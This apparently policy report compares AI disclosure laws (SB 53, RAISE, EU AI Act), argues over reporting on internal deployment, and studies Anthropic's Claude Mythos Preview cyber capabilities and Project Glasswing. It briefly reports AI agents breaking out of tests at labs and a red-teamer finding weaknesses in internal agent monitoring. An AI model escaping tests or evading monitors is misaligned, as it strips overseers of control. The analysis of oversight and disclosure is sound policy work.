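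The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contacts, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It has no section on whistleblowers, so employees must rely on the state's general employment law. Its drafting may also cause trouble, because the clause that exempts internal-use reports from public records requests refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422.

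### The EU's notification and model reports

Like Biden's order, the EU's AI Act starts with a threshold of computing power, but its threshold is a tenth as high. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it, which can be before training ends. The Commission learns from the notice that a very large model exists or soon will, but not whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a browser. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

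Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give the details in a model report. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, and Meta refused. A signatory must give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. The report covers the model's abilities, the company's risk assessment, its safeguards, and its reasons for going ahead.

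The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, while the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires a public report at release but no fuller confidential version for its officials. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code requires companies to describe how a model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also note that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployment.

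Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must report theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has been injured. That makes the Code more useful than SB 53 after a theft but before an attack.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it is unclear how far the duties apply to a model that is not yet on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals (explanatory notes that guide interpretation) also says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's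 rights.

In October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exemption meant the Act did not cover such testing. There are good arguments against that reading. The Act tells companies to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale. It also requires a notification during training, which would make little sense if every duty began at launch. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits poorly with an agent that escapes from one.

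The exemption is easier to defend for a small experiment that stays on the company's computers than for a model that has written the company's commercial software for six months, because that model's work may well be essential to a product.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the proposed rule (revoked; rule never final) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned | Quarterly, then 30 days to answer questions | US Department of Commerce | Training, security and red-team results | Nothing |
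| SB 53, release report (in force) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By deployment | Public | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Everything except redactions |
| SB 53, internal use (in force) | Calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California OES | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| SB 53, incidents (in force) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | OES, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Date, short description, and whether internal use was involved | Nothing directly; OES reports yearly without names |
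| RAISE (from 1 January 2027) | Deployment, calendar or incident | By deployment; every three months or as agreed; 72 or 24 hours | Public for release reports; mainly the new state office for the rest | Much the same as SB 53 | Release reports, minus redactions |
| EU AI Act, notification (in force) | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | The model's place on a list |
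| EU Code, model report (in force for signatories) | Entry to the EU market | By market entry, with a possible short extension | AI Office | Abilities, risks, safeguards and reasons for release | A summary, where necessary |
| EU Code, incidents (in force for signatories) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | What happened and how the company responded | Nothing |

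### Federal attempts to override the states

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the Trump administration's efforts since December 2025 to remove state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

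None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC makes the same objection to the trade commission's plan. The pressure may still matter. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, though the timing alone doesn't prove the lawsuits caused the change.

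Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. They introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE.

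In exchange, the bill would again legally require companies to report to the federal government. They have had no such duty since 2025, apart from the pre-release access that Executive Order 14409 later arranged. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of Commerce who would receive incident reports, license independent verifiers and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

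None of the 11 AI bills that congressional committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. This version of preemption now has better prospects because Democrats will control the House from January. It would probably protect New York's 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer, but someone would have to decide which law is "more protective" when one requires faster reports and the other requires fuller ones.

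### The case against waiting for release

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, argues that disclosure should not depend on release. His practical objection is that releases are already complicated and rushed. If a safety report can delay a launch, managers will press for it to be ready on time whatever its quality. Safety researchers will then spend the busiest weeks of the year rushing out a document they could have written better a month later.

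Greenblatt also thinks most of the danger comes from internal deployment, so a report on launch day comes too late to prevent it. Tying safety work to release may also lead officials and employees to believe that a model is harmless until customers have it. Even people who know better may act as if this were true, because the deadlines focus their attention on the launch.

The most serious problem with a release trigger is that it doesn't cover models that are never released. A company could keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. Greenblatt considers disclosure especially important if internal models are more than a year ahead of public ones, measured at the 2025 pace of progress, or if human engineers mostly manage teams of AI agents. A release trigger could even encourage this secrecy, since a company can avoid an awkward report by not releasing the model.

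Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, within about a month of each release. The quarterly report would also cover an unreleased model if it was noticeably more capable than the company's public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, the rule could apply only above some absolute level of ability. Greenblatt thinks a delay of a few months before publication is probably acceptable, because it gives the company time to decide what to disclose and makes it less likely to reveal an upcoming product.

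Greenblatt opposes, for now, requiring the report before internal deployment begins, even though a report at that point could still prevent harm. The deadline would come even earlier, at an even busier time, and companies would resist describing models they had not announced. It is also hard to specify when internal deployment starts. Ten engineers may try a half-trained model on Monday, a hundred may use an improved version on Thursday, and training may continue throughout.

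Greenblatt accepts that a model may be in use before anyone reports on it. In the meantime, outsiders have to judge it from the report on its predecessor. That works if progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough for any model the company might reasonably train in the next six months.

The six-month margin disappears if progress speeds up enough. If a company reports every three months and may delay publication by two, the public could learn about a model five months after it went into use, just inside the margin. But if AI begins to do much of the research and progress becomes four times as fast, those five months would bring as much progress as 20 months did before. The company would have to publish within six weeks to stay within the margin. Greenblatt agrees that reports would then need to be more frequent. In November 2026, Anthropic said it expected future models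 to double the pace of progress, which suggests that the problem may not be far off.

### What a release trigger does well

Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a risk report, but only employees know when internal use began. A regulator that ties reporting to internal use therefore needs inspectors, informants or a lot of trust in the company. Release also lets customers try the model and compare it with its report.

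A release deadline also gives the state some leverage, because a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to finish any report the law requires first. A quarterly report offers no such incentive, and a compliance department may end up copying the previous one. Companies already run tests and write system cards for launches, so an additional requirement creates less work at that point. Greenblatt concedes that a separate process may be too hard to establish.

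These are good reasons to keep release reports, but not to rely on them alone. SB 53 already combines them with quarterly summaries, and in that respect it follows much of Greenblatt's advice. The important difference is that only the release reports are public. The quarterly summaries go to one state office, which must limit them to staff who need to see them, so outside researchers can't tell whether a summary is careful or a formality.

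Lawmakers could require audits of a company's procedures in addition to reports about its models. An auditor would check whether the company had sensible rules for when to test and disclose, and whether it followed them. Lawmakers would then not have to choose one perfect trigger, since the auditor could object if a company's own trigger came too late. The FRONTIER Act includes independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

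### What a report on internal use should contain

A well-timed report can still lack useful information. Charnock and colleagues try to specify what reports should contain, which SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code leave open. They divide the useful information into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research skill, and whether they are far ahead in a field such as cyberattack. Outsiders could then notice a sudden jump. If the internal model is a variant of a public one, they could also infer something about its safety training. But competitors could learn of a new training run long before launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and publishing after a short delay, with rounded or relative figures for computing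 power.

Information about usage shows how much damage an error could do. A model that suggests code for an engineer to check is less worrying than one that works alone for days on its successor's training data. But a detailed account could reveal the company's research methods, or embarrass it by showing how little humans supervise the model. The public version might therefore mention only "coding assistance", while an evaluator or regulator learns which systems the model can change and how long it runs unsupervised.

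Safety mitigations are the hardest category to publish. Outside experts can find weaknesses that the company has missed. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But the details that help such experts would also help intruders, so Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can usually describe the training methods that shape a model's behavior safely, but should keep the details of the monitors and filters that catch violations confidential.

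Governance covers who may use the model, what they may not do with it, and how staff report problems. These details help outsiders judge whether a few insiders could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company may use a rival's disclosures to argue that its own rules are good enough because the rival's are worse. They think confidential reviews can reduce a company's embarrassment but admit that a regulator may still dislike what it finds.

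They prefer a separate periodic report to another chapter in the system card, because a system card may omit internal work that did not contribute to the released model. To limit the reporting burden, they point to a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that the report's length should depend on what has changed. A company would write a full report after a major jump in ability, but after a quarter with few changes it would do little more than confirm that its previous safety argument still holds.

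A company could understate what its internal model can do, and a reader of the summary would have no way to check. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can later be used against them. That is optimistic for a confidential summary that few people will read. The record will deter a company only if somebody can eventually compare it with the test results, which requires an evaluator with access, an employee willing to speak, or an investigation.

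### One model under every rule

Suppose a large Californian company starts training a model in November 2026, using three times the 10²⁶ threshold. In week 1, beginning on 4 January 2027, tests show that the model can break into well-defended systems without human help, which puts it over the company's own cyber threshold. From week 3, its engineers use the model to write code. The company never releases it, and no accident occurs. The company's next quarterly summaries are due on 31 March, in week 13.

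| Rule or proposal | Who learns something | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 with the quarterly rule, had both survived | US Department of Commerce | October 2026 for the planned training; about week 6 for test results | Training plans, security and cyber test results |
| SB 53 and RAISE, release reports | Nobody | Never | Nothing |
| SB 53, internal use | California OES | Week 13 | A summary of catastrophic risk from internal use |
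| RAISE, internal use, if the model is partly developed or operating in New York | New York's new office | Week 13 | A similar summary |
| EU notification, if the company meant to sell the model there | European Commission | Probably before week 1 | That the model passed 10²⁵ operations |
| EU model report | Nobody | Never | Nothing |
| Greenblatt's quarterly report, with a two-month delay | Public | Week 22 | That the company uses a model well ahead of its public ones, and how it assesses the risk |
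| Charnock and colleagues' report after a significant change | Public, and a regulator or evaluator | About week 3 | Publicly, a jump in cyber ability and an outline of safeguards; confidentially, the details |

The laws in force in January 2027 would not require anyone to tell the public about the danger. Officials would first hear of it 12 weeks after the test, in a summary written by the company. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule and OES considered that reasonable, California officials would not hear of it until the end of June.

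The company could also store the model in week 2 and never use it. It would then have no internal use to assess, and the state summaries might omit the model, although a thief could still take the weights. Charnock and colleagues leave the same gap. Their proposal covers only models that staff use for important internal work, and they treat the risks of other unreleased models as a separate problem.

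The public might still get a hint. If the company materially changed its safety framework in week 4 because of the model, it would have 30 days under SB 53 to publish the new version and its reasons. If a spokesperson claimed in week 5 that none of the company's models could carry out a serious cyberattack alone, the company might be liable for a false statement. An employee on the testing team could report concerns to the attorney general in week 1.

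Even then, the people who run the vulnerable systems might not find out, because neither state law requires the company or the officials to warn them. A hospital could go through the 12 weeks before the first summary, and the months after it, without knowing it had a reason to make its repairs sooner.

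## March to May 2026: The leak and announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic faced much the same choice as that imaginary company. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in well-tested software and turn them into working attacks, often without human help. Some information about the model had already leaked. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems, and told everyone else what the model could do.

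### What people knew and when

Anthropic was using the model to look for flaws in open-source software by February 2026, according to Signal and Syntax (2026), which summarised an early version of the company's public dashboard. By late March, selected customers were testing the model too.

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had found and reviewed the documents. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber abilities and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could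 respond.

After Fortune contacted it, Anthropic closed the store and blamed human error. It confirmed that it was testing a new model with early-access customers and called the model a "step change" in performance. Its spokesperson mentioned advances in cybersecurity but did not repeat the draft's warnings.

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell after the report. Investors knew that Anthropic was worried about cybersecurity, but they had no test results. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the industry's largest companies, turned out to be partners in Anthropic's plan. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so some companies may have known more about it than their shareholders did.

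Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after its programme for giving defenders access to it. The other launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The leaked draft had already proposed giving defenders a head start, so the leak didn't force Anthropic into this plan, though it may have affected the timing.

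Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It did not say when those talks began, so it is unclear whether the government learned about the model before Fortune reported on it.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| By February | Anthropic's staff | How well the model found flaws in widely used software |
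| By late March | Early-access customers and some partners | What it could do in their own hands |
| 26 March | The public | That the model existed, and that a draft described serious cyber risks |
| By 7 April | US officials | Its offensive and defensive cyber abilities |
| 7 April | The public | Test scores, examples of repaired flaws, and a system card |
| 22 May | The public | Partners' results and the number of flaws found and patched |
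| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | That they could use the model if they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Anyone | What a model of this class could do, with the release of Claude Fable 5 |

Claude Fable 5 was the first generally available version, though a US export-control directive soon suspended access to it. The public had 63 days' notice of its release counting from the announcement, or 75 days counting from the leak. OpenAI later gave 27 days' notice for Astra.

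Outside customers had access to the model at least 12 days before Anthropic published its system card. Whether SB 53 required the card sooner depends on whether those customers were mainly evaluating the model, since the law exempts that kind of access.

### What Anthropic published and what it held back

The system card was 244 pages long. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't making commercially available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published more detail on cyberattacks the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

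The most striking result was Mythos Preview's improvement over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla then repaired. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview, released about two months after Opus 4.6, produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way another 29 times. The target was a test version of one part of Firefox, without the sandbox and other defences that protect a real user, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over an ordinary computer.

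In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic also said it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. It described a few that maintainers had already fixed. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic did not describe them or, in most cases, name the software. This followed the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, but it meant readers could not check the most alarming claim.

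To support that claim, Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 flaws. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic had chosen the flaws that looked most serious for human review, so they were not a random sample.

Larger reviews were less favourable to the model. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those two ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

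The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November shows that Claude and outside security firms agreed exactly on the severity of 88% of 1,868 findings, almost the same rate as in April. But this covers only findings that Anthropic had selected for its disclosure ledger, and agreement was lowest for those Claude rated critical, where the firms agreed on 170 of 302 (56%). In April, Anthropic had suggested that it might have more than a thousand additional critical flaws if the early rate of agreement held, but the rate did not hold for critical findings.

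### How the hash commitments worked

Anthropic wanted some way to prove that it already had the flaws it couldn't describe. It published 15 hash commitments, each for a secret report or a piece of attack code. For a flaw in a phone's lock screen, for example, the process works like this:

1. Anthropic saves its document about the flaw as a file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. Anthropic used a version that produces 224 bits, which it printed as 56 letters and digits.
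3. It publishes the code and keeps the file secret.
4. Once the phone's maker has fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can run it through SHA-3 and check that the same code comes out.

Anthropic can't quietly improve the file in the meantime, because changing even a comma produces a completely different code. To cheat, it would need two different files with the same code. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about 2¹¹² attempts, which would take roughly 160 million years on a machine making a billion billion attempts a second.

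An attacker can't work backwards from the code to the file either. The only known approach is to guess the whole file, run the guess through SHA-3 and compare the codes, and a technical report has far too many possible wordings for this to work. Readers could still tell what kind of target each file concerned, because Anthropic put a label such as "lock screen bypass" beside each code.

This secrecy depends on the file being hard to guess. If a company committed to a one-word verdict on a model, such as "dangerous" or "safe", anyone could run both words through SHA-3 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company would have to add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it.

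A code proves very little until Anthropic releases the file behind it, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files could be empty. Even after the release, the code proves only that the file existed when Anthropic published the code. Experts still have to judge how severe the flaw is. The code also doesn't show how much humans helped the model, since a skilled researcher could have written the same report. And 15 files can't establish that Anthropic had found thousands of flaws.

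Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. The code for a finding stays on the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws the finding, so the company can't erase its mistakes. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code first appeared. Garrity found that Anthropic left the ledger unchanged from 22 May until about the start of September. If an entry dated July first appeared in September, it proves only that the file existed by September.

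### Whether Anthropic kept its promises

On 7 April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by a persistent critic of the company, advised organisations to wait until then before making any decision that relied on Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic's update of 22 May, on day 45, covered most of what the company had promised, including partners' results and the number of patches. Anthropic put off fuller details until users had installed the patches. No separate report appears to have followed in July. Anthropic kept its promise as worded, but disappointed anyone waiting for a document that would let outsiders verify the main claims.

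Anthropic also promised to open each of the 15 original commitments within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the 90 days ended on 6 July and the additional 45 on 20 August. Outsiders couldn't work out the real deadlines, because Anthropic did not publish the date of each report. If it reported a flaw in June, for instance, it had until at least October.

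On 17 July, all 15 commitments were still unopened. This did not clearly break the promise, since the April post described work from the previous month and even the earliest deadlines had probably not passed. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic opened them on time after that. By November, its dashboard gave details of many repaired flaws, but the ledger uses a longer version of SHA-3, so readers can't simply match its codes to the ones from April. A company that makes such a promise should print the deadline next to each code.

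### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could solve any challenge at that level before April 2025.

The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so the improvement was clear but much smaller than in the Firefox results.

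The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. By 22 May, the institute had seen it complete both simulations.

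*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared results on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

Much of the disagreement over the model comes from the difference between finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) pointed out that Aisle, a security company, had used smaller public models to replicate many of the discoveries that Anthropic described. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Repeating a published discovery is easier than making it, because the tester knows there is something to find. But even if public models are just as good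 at finding flaws, that doesn't address Anthropic's main reason for holding Mythos Preview back. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

### What the head start achieved

Anthropic reported after a month that partners with early access had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had fixed in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

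These are the clearest benefits of Anthropic's decision, and they came from access to the model. Mozilla could not have repaired those flaws just by knowing that the model existed. The announcement probably encouraged some organisations without access to search their code with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product based on one of its public models, Claude Opus 4.7, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. No one can say how many of those flaws they would have patched without the announcement.

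Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a harder time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had repaired 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Fable 5 came out 18 days after that count, so the head start ended before most of these projects had finished their repairs.

Anthropic couldn't keep up with its own discoveries either. According to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by 8 October and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Delay can make a report redundant even when the flaw stays secret. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed the problem before Anthropic told them about it.

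In the November figures, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 repairs from 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this with the 629 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck had used the number marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic also counted repairs by maintainers who never replied to its report. Neither figure includes what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products. Repairs are better compared with the number of flaws reported than with all findings, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, which is still low after seven months.

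Some reports wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had examined 34, found that 19 were not security flaws, and confirmed six as low in severity.

Two months was enough for large firms to search and repair much of their own software, but not for volunteers to deal with thousands of reports. More notice would have helped the volunteers only if they had also been given people to check the reports and write the repairs. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations in April and announced a $35 million fund in August.

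### The charge that the warning was marketing

Critics accused Anthropic of hype, as critics of GPT-2 had accused OpenAI, but more forcefully. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* described the threat as "ALL marketing and no real results" and complained that the long system card didn't include a count of the unknown flaws. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an industry insider said Anthropic's warnings were hype designed to help it corner the market. Schneier on Security called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

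Anthropic did stand to make money from the model. Once partners had used up their share of $100 million in free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they gave the model and $125 per million it produced. So the company withheld the model from the public while building a market for it among some of the world's richest businesses. The leaked draft doesn't establish Anthropic's motive. It shows that the company was describing the danger before it had to answer reporters' questions, but the company wrote it for a product launch.

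The motive matters less than whether the claims were true. Independent tests support the claim about exploits, which was the main reason for the limited release. The evidence for a unique ability to find flaws is weaker, and outsiders still can't verify the early totals. OpenAI had published no measurement of the harm it feared from GPT-2, whereas a government institute tested Mythos Preview and published results within weeks. That made the warning much more credible than Anthropic's own posts could have.

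VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two, which it took as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. But private reporting is meant to get flaws repaired before anyone attacks them, so the low number could also mean that the programme worked. The figure also doesn't measure what attackers could have done with the model, because Anthropic hadn't given them access. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had a commercial interest in the argument.

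### Who got protection first

Nearly all the launch partners were large American companies. Schneier on Security objected that Anthropic was deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure would get protection first, and that people who had no say would be harmed by its mistakes. A hospital running old software learned of the danger on the same day as the attackers, and could not use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

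Anthropic could reply that repairs to common software protect everyone who uses it. If Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital that runs it is safer even without access to the model. Wider access would also have created more opportunities for theft or misuse. These are good reasons to begin with a small group, but they don't show that Anthropic picked the right one. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented at first. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

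Access terms could also limit what partners told others. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* quoted a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. This is a sensible minimum for any early-access agreement. A bank that finds a flaw in software that other banks use should be able to tell its regulator and the software's maker, even if the details remain secret from everyone else.

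A public authority might have chosen more fairly, though perhaps more slowly. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body could eventually take over this work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the restricted launch was justified because it had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models spread. In October, the company let qualifying security professionals apply for three levels of access.

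### What rivals and attackers learned

Rivals learned from the announcement that a model could develop exploits far better than any model on the market. Carlini and colleagues also explained that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills, which had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This hint was what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because a competitor could conclude that it only had to continue the general improvements it was already pursuing.

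Other companies soon had comparable models. OpenAI restricted access to one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI and the French company Mistral soon offered alternatives to organisations left out of Glasswing. In May, Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench. By 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for Astra on the same test.

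Anthropic's announcement didn't necessarily cause any of this. OpenAI had warned about its models' rising cyber scores in December 2025, and Nolan reported that OpenAI had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, to identify software flaws. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out too soon after the announcement for OpenAI to have built the model's underlying abilities in response. The announcement may have influenced when OpenAI offered the model and how the company described it. It may also have led competitors to spend more on cyber skills during the summer, but no public evidence shows how much. Two rivals, Google and Microsoft, were also among the first to see Mythos Preview because they were launch partners.

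Secrecy would therefore have gained Anthropic little time over OpenAI. It might have gained more over a company that was further behind and had not realised what was possible. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so by its own estimate even that advantage would have been short.

Attackers learned that AI could help them develop exploits, though some already knew. In 2025, a group working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. Attackers also got little use out of Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. The report covers selected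 cases on Anthropic's own services, so it can't rule out misuse that Anthropic missed.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap, freely downloadable models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

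There is little reason to think the Mythos announcement caused this rise, which began about five months later. The attackers relied on models that were available to them. Some may have taken the idea from Anthropic's warning and spent the summer building tools, which would be hard to detect. But cheap models and illegally resold access would explain the increase even if Anthropic had said nothing in April.

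## June to September 2026: The US government asks to see models first

Anthropic decided for itself which outsiders could use Claude Mythos Preview before the public. The US government soon wanted a say in such decisions. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to let federal officials test powerful models early. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's newest models offline, which made it harder for companies to refuse early testing.

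### What Executive Order 14409 contains

The order's main provisions on new models concern only cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for those abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, makes the final decision.

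Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These conditions protect the company's secrets, but the order does not specify whether a company may tell the public that the NSA has designated its model.

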